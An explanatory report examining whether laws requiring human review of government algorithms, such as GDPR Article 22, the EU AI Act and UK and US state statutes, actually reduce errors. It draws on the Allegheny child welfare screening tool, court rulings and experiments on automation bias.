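# Human oversight mandates for government algorithms: do they protect people or only make flawed systems acceptable?

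## What human oversight mandates are and why they are criticised

A human oversight mandate is a law, official policy or court ruling that lets a public body use an algorithm in decisions about people on condition that a human oversees its outputs. Government algorithms are computer systems that make, recommend or inform a public body's decision about a person, such as programs that estimate a defendant's chance of rearrest or work out who qualifies for a benefit. The European Union, Canada and Washington State all have such mandates. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the policy scholar Ben Green (2022) argues that these mandates fail to protect people and make it easier for agencies to adopt systems they should not use. Whether he is right depends partly on what reviewers do when an algorithm is wrong, and partly on political and value questions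 that experiments cannot settle.

### One decision at a child welfare hotline

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a risk assessment algorithm that produces a score estimating how likely an event is. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the screening process in which the county uses the tool. State law requires the county to investigate every report alleging abuse as the statute defines it. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, which mostly allege neglect. A call screener records the allegation, checks the county's records on the family and recommends either an investigation or no further action. A supervisor then approves the recommendation.

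The screener runs the tool before recommending anything. The tool draws on birth, court and jail records, use of other county services, and earlier reports about the household, but not on race. For each child, it estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees only the highest score among the children, on a scale from 1 to 20.

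Some scores also trigger a default decision. The county's Department of Human Services explains the rules in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). If the score is 18 or more and the household has a child under 16, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number and sets the decision to "investigate". If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it sets the decision to "do not investigate". Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. An older version of the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page said that calls at the highest level "must be investigated", but the flag has never been that binding in practice. Staff followed it in 61 per cent of flagged cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening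 Tool* (2019).

In this report, a reviewer is an official who checks an algorithm's output and may override it, meaning depart from it. The screener and the supervisor are both reviewers. Like judges and police officers, they are front-line government staff who apply policy to individual cases. Human oversight means human judgment on a particular output. It can come before the output takes effect, as in Allegheny, or afterwards, as when an official re-examines a computer's refusal of a benefit because the applicant complained.

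Now suppose the score is wrong. If it is low, the screener may drop a call that describes something alarming because nothing on the screen flagged it. If it is high, the screener may send an investigator even though the caller's account points to a minor problem that has already been solved. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls the first mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Together they make up automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. People can also ignore a good tool after seeing it fail once or twice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Both tendencies can hurt people, since a wrongly closed call may leave a child in danger and an investigation burdens a family even when it finds nothing. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80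 of these decisions a day, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice.

### Why agencies want the score and others object to it

The tool's designers stress consistency as the reason for using it. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of them, told LAist that a family's fate should not depend on "the randomness of which worker or which supervisor" handles the call. Another reason is accuracy. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that before 2016, screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county had no assessment tool at the time, so "risk" here presumably means risk as the model later scored it, which somewhat favours the model in the comparison. Agencies also hope to save money and staff time, though the one estimate the department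 cites, from a trial in Colorado, is a modest reduction of about 5 per cent in processing time per report.

These hopes now have federal backing. The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offers $6 million to about ten child welfare agencies. The notice describes professional judgment as critical but "prone to error when used on its own", particularly where staff turnover is high and caseloads are large.

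Green objects that algorithms governments have used in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare have had high error rates, and cites evidence that many of them disadvantage women, minorities and people on low incomes. The people affected often aren't told that an algorithm played a part and have no real chance to contest it. Algorithms can also consider only the information their designers include, a limitation that worried some of Allegheny's own screeners. In a survey reported in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), only half of the screeners who responded were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. The doubters worried that it ignored a family's particular circumstances. A family might, for instance, already be receiving services that were improving matters at home. Protesters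 elsewhere have made the same complaint, carrying placards that read "Families over Algorithms".

In Allegheny County, staff and algorithm together could be less racially biased than either alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the county introduced its screening tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children, and that the tool's introduction narrowed the gap by 3.3 points. (Two of the three authors helped build the tool, according to the current version of the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page.) *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which the tool's own predictions were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding them. These findings are compatible because the first compares screeners who have the tool with screeners who lack it,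 while the second compares screeners who have the tool with the tool running alone, which the county has never tried.

### Rules, discretion and the reviewer between them

These hopes and objections reflect a tension between fixed rules and official discretion that is much older than computers. A fixed rule sets out in advance which facts count and what follows from them. It treats like cases alike and lets people predict what the state will do, but it works badly in cases nobody foresaw. Discretion lets an official respond to the person in front of her, but the outcome may then depend on which official decides and on her prejudices. Green takes the point from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who saw an "essential paradox" in front-line work: the public wants officials to treat everyone equally and also to treat each person as an individual. Doing more of one means doing less of the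 other, and there is no formula for the right balance.

Algorithms work like rules. This is true even of a statistical model like Allegheny's, which its developers derived from nearly 77,000 past reports instead of writing its conditions by hand. The same inputs produce the same score, and facts outside the inputs do not affect it.

Adding a human reviewer seems to combine the consistency of an algorithm with the discretion of a person, who can notice the grandmother who has just moved in to help. In Allegheny's procedure, the default works as a rule and the supervisor's override restores discretion. Advocates describe such tools in the same terms. The think tank FREOPP (2026), which urges child welfare agencies to adopt predictive analytics, says this is "not about replacing people with algorithms". The federal grant notice asks applicants both how they will set risk thresholds and what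 opportunities they will leave for "clinical overrides".

Consistency and individual judgment compete within each case, because overriding the algorithm gives up some consistency and deferring to it gives up individual judgment. Adding a reviewer improves on the algorithm alone only if the overrides occur where the score is wrong or leaves out something that matters. Mandates seldom address this directly. Many restrict only solely automated decisions, which are those made with no human involvement or too little to count legally. Stricter ones require meaningful human involvement, a standard meant to exclude token review, though lawyers and regulators disagree about its exact content. As of 2022, Green had found no policy that required an agency to test beforehand whether its staff and its algorithm worked well together.

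### Green's argument, step by step

Green's case against mandates runs through five claims, and they are not all of the same kind.

1. Legislators, courts and agencies that rely on human oversight assume that a reviewer can recognise a bad output and correct it. This is an empirical claim about policy, which Green supports with a survey of 41 policy documents; their authors rarely cite evidence that review works.

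2. Reviewers mostly cannot do it. They follow wrong advice, reject sound advice, and have trouble telling one from the other. This too is empirical, and new experiments or field data could overturn it. Green himself notes an exception in Allegheny, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners overrode many mistaken scores.

3. Since the errors get through, the promise of review lowers scrutiny of the algorithm without lowering the harm. The name for this process is legitimation: a safeguard makes a system appear acceptable, whether or not the safeguard works. Here Green makes a causal claim about politics. It implies that officials or the public would have resisted the algorithm, or insisted on a better one, had nobody promised them a human check. He argues it from court reasoning and agency statements, and offers no comparison between places with a mandate and places without one.

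4. Mandates move blame downwards, from the leaders who chose the algorithm and the vendors who built it to the front-line staff who used it. That blame moves in this way is a causal claim. That it ought to rest with leaders and vendors is a value judgment, and Green holds it even for a world in which review worked.

5. An agency should therefore have to justify an algorithm before using it. Green calls his alternative institutional oversight: the agency makes its case with evidence, and the public or an accountable body approves it. The first stage, a written case with test results for using the algorithm in a given decision, is the pre-deployment justification. This conclusion is a value judgment about who should carry the burden of proof when evidence is thin. Someone could accept all the facts above and still put the burden elsewhere, on the ground that delay leaves children to the errors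 of unaided staff.

The weakest step in the criticism is inferring that review does not reduce harm because reviewers are unreliable. A reviewer who caught one error in five would be unreliable but still worth having, unless she also spoiled as many correct outputs as she repaired. Green thinks something like this happens, because in most of the studies he cites people override algorithms in the wrong cases. The argument therefore needs evidence about the net effect of overrides, not just a count of missed errors. Good results for a whole system do not show whether overrides help, either. The narrower racial gap in Allegheny came mainly from high-risk reports, where the default to investigate usually applies. This suggests that the default produced much of the narrowing, and it leaves open what the overrides contributed.

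Green also makes a moral argument that does not depend on this evidence. He argues that even a flawless reviewer could not make acceptable an algorithm that violates rights, expands surveillance or entrenches inequality, and would make it harder for critics to oppose such an algorithm. His main example is facial recognition in policing. The argument will not persuade readers who find accurate facial recognition acceptable.

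In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in current US federal and state plans for government AI. He calls the logic "politically reassuring" and warns policymakers against confusing a human's presence with a human's judgment.

### What the critique leaves alone

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, such as a judge's choice whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. The term excludes the control that citizens, councils or public task forces exercise over whether a system should exist and on what terms, which Green wants to increase. Evidence that call screeners miss errors is therefore evidence against relying on screeners, but not against democratic supervision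 of the agency.

He also explicitly rejects letting algorithms decide alone, as well as a general ban on government algorithms. He would leave decisions entirely to people when they require a great deal of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. He would let an algorithm do most of the deciding only when it has proved trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion, and even then he allows a human to supervise. In other cases, people would decide unaided by default, and an agency could introduce an algorithm only after tests had shown that it improved their decisions.

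## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Some mandates let an official comply by signing off a computer's decision, while others require her to reach an independent judgment on the case. Green's survey of 41 policy documents shows which of these governments had chosen by 2022. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and looked for documents from the vendors and managers of two controversial sets of tools, criminal justice risk assessments and the Allegheny screening tool. He kept the documents that contained some official mandate or guidance on human oversight, which were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents about the two sets of tools.

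Green drew his categories from the documents instead of fixing them beforehand, noting each document's central principle and any mechanism for putting it into practice. He found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". These numbers do not measure how common each approach is worldwide, partly because Green chose ten of the documents for their connection with controversial tools. All 20 documents in the first group, which demands least of the reviewer, are laws or bills, compared with only three in the other two groups combined.

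### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known law in the first group is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa have similar default bans on solely automated decisions. Other countries, such as Brazil and Uganda, allow these decisions but give protections to the people they affect.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person if it is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of housing benefit would. Automated processing can include profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone.

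Where all three conditions hold, an organisation may not make the decision that way unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public bodies, because a legislature can pass a law that lets an agency automate its decisions. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

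Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The reviewer therefore becomes involved after the automated decision, when someone who has been refused asks for a human. An official then looks at the case again and can change the result. Twelve of the laws in Green's first group explicitly include a right of this kind.

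Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London Councils, distinguishes two roles for human review. Review before a decision helps determine whether the decision counts as solely automated, and review can also be something the law requires. An agency that involves a human early enough may therefore never have to provide a review later.

Green doubts that the right to ask for a human reviewer protects many people. They have to ask after the decision has harmed them, many lack the knowledge or means to do so, and a correction can be slow. An official could also easily comply in name only, by opening the file, looking at the same data the computer used and confirming the refusal.

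### How nominal review escapes the rule, and what SCHUFA changed

Read literally, Article 22 stops applying as soon as any human takes part in the decision. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on 200 computer-generated refusals a day has taken part in each of them. Green, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, points out that the rule may encourage agencies to add superficial review. The rule also doesn't cover many of the systems that people object to most, because a human usually makes the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare. If Allegheny County were in Europe, Article 22, read literally, would not cover its call screening, since a supervisor approves each recommendation.

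Regulators first tried to close this gap through guidance. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advised that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has "rubber-stamped". But guidance does not bind courts, and it left organisations another way to avoid Article 22, by having one organisation compute a score and another act on it.

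The EU Court of Justice ruled on that arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

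Under that argument, Article 22 would have protected nobody in her position, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank could have pointed to an employee who had made one. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it did not have the information. The Court rejected the argument and held that computing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

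The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer, because the test is how far the score determines the outcome. Its wording concerns contracts, but its reasoning would seem to apply to a welfare office that buys a fraud score from a vendor and nearly always acts on it. The Court also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the right to human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the result. This matters for public bodies because Article 22 itself spells out those rights only for decisions based on contract or consent.

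The Court did not say how much reliance is "strong". Allegheny's staff followed the high-risk flag in most cases but far from all, and the judgment does not settle whether that would qualify. It is also less clear how the ruling applies when the same agency produces the score and makes the decision, because the Court was partly concerned that splitting the work between two organisations would leave the person without an explanation. Even a clear finding that Article 22 applies would only bring in the exceptions and safeguards, including the right to have a human look again, without improving the review itself.

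A further problem is that the rate at which reviewers agree with an algorithm does not show whether they depart from it in the right cases. Green notes that both the Working Party and the ICO treated frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But a reviewer may accept 98 per cent of outputs through inattention or because that many are right, and an agency whose staff rejected outputs at random could still reach a respectable override rate.

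### Telling officials to use their discretion

The second approach applies even when a human already makes the decision. In some of the 14 documents, the duty depends on how serious the decision is. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision where the likely impact is "high" or "very high". In the ten documents about risk assessments, using the tool is enough to trigger the duty.

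Under these documents, the reviewer should treat the output as advice and remain willing to reject it. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk assessment for criminal justice, wrote that staff "should be encouraged to use their professional judgment" and override the score where appropriate. Arnold Ventures, which developed a tool for pretrial release decisions, stressed that judges do not have to follow it. Courts have taken the same position. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores in sentencing on condition that judges kept their discretion.

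Most of these rules allow reviewers to disagree with an algorithm but don't require them to check its output. A judge has formally used her discretion even if she follows the algorithm's score in every case without questioning it, or departs from it out of prejudice. Some procedures make disagreeing more work than agreeing, because they require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. That may discourage careless overrides, but it also gives busy officials a reason to accept outputs they doubt.

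### Requiring "meaningful" input

The third approach tries to exclude token review directly. Its trigger varies. The European guidance uses "meaningful" to decide whether a process counts as solely automated, while a Washington State law of 2020 applies the word to high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. Green found that the seven documents suggest three elements of meaningful review:

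- The reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm.
- She understands how the system works and can interpret its output.
- She does not depend on the output, and weighs it together with all the other relevant information.

The requirement that reviewers weigh all the information independently is the hardest to meet or check. An agency can document a reviewer's training and her authority to override the algorithm, but it can't as easily document how she thinks. For a benefits claim, she would need to read the applicant's letters and medical evidence as well as the score. A caseworker with three minutes per file could have the required training and authority but not enough time to do this.

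The documents leave most practical questions open, including how long a review should take, how well the reviewer must understand a statistical model, and how an outsider could tell whether she made up her own mind. Washington's law does define "meaningful human review", but only as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. Green accepts that a law may reasonably use a flexible standard, applied according to context, but he objects that nobody has a test for whether a particular arrangement meets it. Under this approach, token compliance would probably consist of a training record, a written procedure and an override button that staff seldom have time to use.

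### The AI Act's longer list

Green's survey included the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act. The final Act entered into force in August 2024, and its Article 14 sets out what oversight involves in more detail than the GDPR does. The oversight rules apply to systems in the Act's high-risk categories, even when a human makes every final decision. These categories include many government uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, policing and migration. Systems that do not materially influence a decision are exempt unless they profile people.

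Article 14 requires providers, the companies or bodies that develop a system, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity.

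The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

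Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum when EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate.

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The European Parliament had earlier warned that people might come to trust AI above their own judgment, and noted that a human in the loop could not always serve as a corrective. The final Act's introductory notes no longer contain that explicit warning, but the Act still requires providers to make it possible for human reviewers to be aware of automation bias.

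Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty concerning awareness of automation bias, which applies only to the provider, falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few. Automation bias occurs where people use the system, and research traces it to workload, motivation and organisation as well as software design. A provider does not control how many cases an agency gives each official. Article 26 separately requires the agency, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A provider could arguably meet much of its own duty with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual, and an official can be aware of a bias without being able to resist it.

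Article 14 also requires that overseers be *able* to do certain things, but not that they do them in any given case. An official who understands the system, knows about automation bias and can override the output may accept every recommendation without breaching it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as migration, employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Most government algorithms that score or sort people are stand-alone systems. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier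 than expected compliance burden to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

Systems already in use may have even longer. As worded before the Omnibus, *Article 111* of the Act gave providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. That deadline applied to older systems whose design does not change significantly.

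The Omnibus also softened a general duty relevant to reviewers' competence. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Under the new wording, Cuatrecasas explains, organisations must take measures to support that understanding but need not bring anyone to a specific level. The Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty on organisations, but Parliament insisted on keeping this weaker version.

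### Britain puts "meaningful" into statute

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This moved the standard from regulators' guidance into the legal definition, so an organisation can no longer argue that having a reviewer click "approve" is enough.

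The same Act made solely automated decisions easier to justify. The old Article 22 prohibited them unless an exception applied. The new rules generally permit them, provided that people are told about the decision and can make representations, request human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. For many decisions, human review has therefore changed from a condition of using the algorithm to something a dissatisfied person can request afterwards. Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the government's approach and the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making".

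The Act does little to define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO's existing guidance is more detailed. It says reviewers should take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and consider other relevant factors as well as the system's output.

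Organisations can misjudge how this test applies to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about automated recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" without meaningful human involvement and without realising it. The finding shows that an organisation's own account of its human involvement is weak evidence, though it covers only recruitment by employers and so does not show how often public bodies make the same mistake.

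In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses, called for a stronger rule, concluding that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not make human involvement meaningful. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises the committee's view that the reviewer should also be informed and independent enough to reach an objective judgement that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that judgement in the time available.

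The committee wants ministers to write its point into data protection law through regulations. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee also recommended requiring approval for high-risk AI systems before anyone provides or deploys them. The ICO had told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, gave 14 November 2026 as the deadline for the government's reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

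### American states and their own agencies

Several US states have passed laws on their own agencies' use of AI since Green's survey, and these laws differ in how much they rely on a human reviewer. New York's LOADinG Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, resembled the strictest documents in the survey. It restricted automated decision-making in public assistance and in other functions that materially affect people's rights or welfare. Agencies needed legal authority to use such systems and had to keep them under "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to be trained, understand the system's risks and limitations, and have authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. An amending law in early 2025 moved the emphasis to inventories of AI systems and public disclosure.

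Montana's House Bill 178 of 2025 limits how state and local government may use AI and requires a human in a responsible position to review certain recommendations and decisions. Texas's Senate Bill 1964 of the same year requires the state's technology department to write a code of ethics for public bodies that covers human oversight and control, so what the reviewer must do depends on that code.

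Kentucky and Maryland put more weight on informing the public and managing risk. Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 of 2025 requires agencies to disclose their use of AI in decisions about residents and directs the state's technology office to set standards for it. Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 relies on inventories and impact assessments of high-risk systems. Residents of either state may find it easier to learn that an algorithm was used in their case, which they need to know before they can ask for a review of its role.

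### Whether any of these laws requires proof that review works

None of these mandates requires an agency to show that its reviewers catch the algorithm's errors. They mostly regulate the reviewer's authority, training, information and access to an override. These are easier to check than her performance, and some are surely necessary, since an official without authority to change a decision cannot correct it. But they do not guarantee that she will be accurate.

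Washington's facial recognition law requires an agency to test the service in operational conditions before using it for decisions with significant effects. It does not require a similar test of the people who review the matches. Canada's directive and the US federal memorandum on agencies' use of AI also require some testing before use, mainly of the system.

The AI Act requires two kinds of paperwork on human oversight. Providers must assess in their technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy many kinds of high-risk system, and must describe in that assessment how they will carry out human oversight. Neither document has to include how many wrong outputs reviewers corrected in a trial, or how many correct ones they changed to wrong ones.

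Laux and Ruschemeier point out that showing automation bias in a particular case often requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which for many decisions nobody knows. If a call screener closes a report and the child later comes to no visible harm, closing it may still have been wrong. Benefit decisions are often easier to check, because a specialist with the full file can work out what the rules entitled the applicant to. An agency could give its staff a set of such cases, some with wrong outputs, and count how many errors they caught. Because the AI Act uses the word "effectively", a court might one day ask for results of that kind. Elsewhere, an agency could satisfy the rules on human review while its reviewers missed most of the algorithm's errors.

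## How reviewers respond to wrong advice in experiments

Experiments can supply the error counts that the laws do not require. Researchers choose cases whose outcomes they already know, show an algorithm's advice to only some participants, and compare the results. On the whole, the results support Green's claim that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. The support is strongest where reviewers have no information that the algorithm lacks, but caseworkers usually do have such information.

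### When review reduces errors

Take a decision with only two possible answers, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. Suppose the algorithm gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer looks at every output, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The errors she missed then make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors she created make up (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is the sum of the two:

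e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is lower than e. For that, the errors she corrects, ec, must outnumber the errors she creates, (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

c/f > (1 − e)/e

The left side measures how selective she is, meaning how many times more likely she is to overturn a wrong output than a correct one. The right side is the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones.

In a made-up example, an agency's algorithm gets 10 per cent of 1,000 claims wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the wrong outputs and overturns 5 per cent of the right ones. She has some ability to tell them apart, since she is six times more likely to overturn a wrong output than a right one. But there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so she corrects 30 errors and creates 45, raising the total number of errors from 100 to 115. If the algorithm had got 30 per cent of the claims wrong,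 the same reviewer would have lowered the total from 300 to 245.

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 35 | 245 |

This reviewer adds as many errors as they remove when the algorithm errs in about 14 per cent of cases. Reviewers of better algorithms therefore have to be more selective to reduce errors. An agency that replaces a poor algorithm with a good one will probably make fewer errors overall, but its reviewers may start adding more errors than they remove, even if they work exactly as before. They may even become less selective, because they have less reason to look for errors when they rarely find any.

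The example also illustrates the earlier point that an override rate gives little information. With the 10 per cent algorithm, the reviewer overrides 75 outputs in 1,000. A reviewer who overrode 75 wrong outputs would leave 25 errors, while one who overrode 75 correct outputs would leave 175. All three reviewers have an override rate of 7.5 per cent.

The formula gives every error the same weight, but an agency may consider some errors worse than others. If wrongly refusing a disabled claimant is much worse than wrongly paying someone, a reviewer who mostly corrects wrongful refusals could be worth having even if she raises the total number of errors.

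Reviewers can fail in three ways, and each needs a different test. They can defer to wrong advice, which keeps c low, or override right advice, which raises f. They can also follow advice more readily when it fits a prejudice. This may shift errors onto one group without changing the overall error rate, so researchers can detect it only by comparing how reviewers treat different people.

### Reviewers compared with the algorithm alone

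In June 2018, Green and Chen tested how people use a risk assessment like those American courts consult before trial (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019). They trained a model on the records of felony defendants, using each person's age, type of offence, past failures to appear in court, and number of prior arrests and convictions. It was about as accurate as tools already in use. They then recruited 554 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

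Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be rearrested if released. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate. All the defendants had been released, so Green and Chen knew whether each had missed court or been rearrested, and they paid participants more for accurate estimates.

People made better predictions with the model's advice, but still did worse than the model alone. With a predicted risk of 50 per cent as the cut-off, unaided participants wrongly rated 17.7 per cent of the defendants who caused no trouble as likely to cause it. This false positive rate was 14.8 per cent for participants who saw the model's estimate and 10.1 per cent for the model alone. Over the 25 defendants each participant assessed, 24 per cent of the participants with advice made better predictions than the model and 64 per cent made worse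 ones.

Participants were bad at judging when to rely on themselves. The more confident they were in their predictions, the worse those predictions tended to be, and their opinion of the model's accuracy had no detectable relation to its actual accuracy on the defendants they assessed. Twenty-five uncertain cases may be too few to learn this from. Still, a reviewer who cannot tell whether she or the algorithm is more reliable has no sound basis for deciding when to override it.

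The same pattern appears in a much larger body of research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is roughly what a reviewer does.

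Because the experiments measured success differently, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Researchers conventionally call a g of about 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

Supporters and critics of mandates can each cite one of these figures. Which is relevant depends on what the agency would do without the mandate. The experiments suggest that an algorithm would make decisions more accurate if staff would otherwise decide unaided, but that adding a reviewer may well make them less accurate if the agency would otherwise automate them fully.

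The result also depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
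|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, with about 2.7 right outputs for every wrong one, so participants had to be equally selective about overruling it to improve on its results. They were selective enough with the birds, making 17 fewer errors per 100 cases than the AI, but not with the hotel reviews, where they made four more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer. This hypothesis fits Green and Chen's participants, who predicted less accurately than the model and could not tell when it was right.

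The finding is a problem for agencies that buy an algorithm because they believe it is more accurate than their staff. If it is, review by those staff will probably introduce more errors than it removes. Review is more likely to help if the staff are more accurate, but then the algorithm is most useful as a second opinion for them.

These averages are a poor guide to how any one agency will do. Nearly all the variation between the results (97.7 per cent, on the usual measure) reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of it. They also warn that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble the way organisations use AI. They doubt that journals' preference for positive findings distorted the result, because they would expect that preference to favour studies in which humans and AI did well together.

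### Whether people intervene when the advice is worst

A reviewer could still be useful if she let small errors pass but stopped large ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people do this. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 participants in Switzerland to predict how American school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw 20 student profiles, each with nine facts such as the student's favourite subject, family background and educational ambitions.

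Before every block of five profiles, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova told them that both sources were equally accurate on average, and selected the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, which rank students on a scale of 100. One group had to let the chosen source make the prediction, while the other could adjust the recommendation before submitting it.

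Participants who could not adjust the algorithm's recommendations chose to use it 66 per cent of the time. Those who could adjust them chose it 7 percentage points more often. Being able to intervene therefore made people more willing to use the algorithm, whether or not this made the results more accurate.

Letting people adjust the predictions made them slightly less accurate. Predictions missed the student's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average in the group that could adjust them, and by 17.4 in the group that could not. The difference is small, about 3 per cent of the average error, but statistically significant (p = 0.04), which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in 100.

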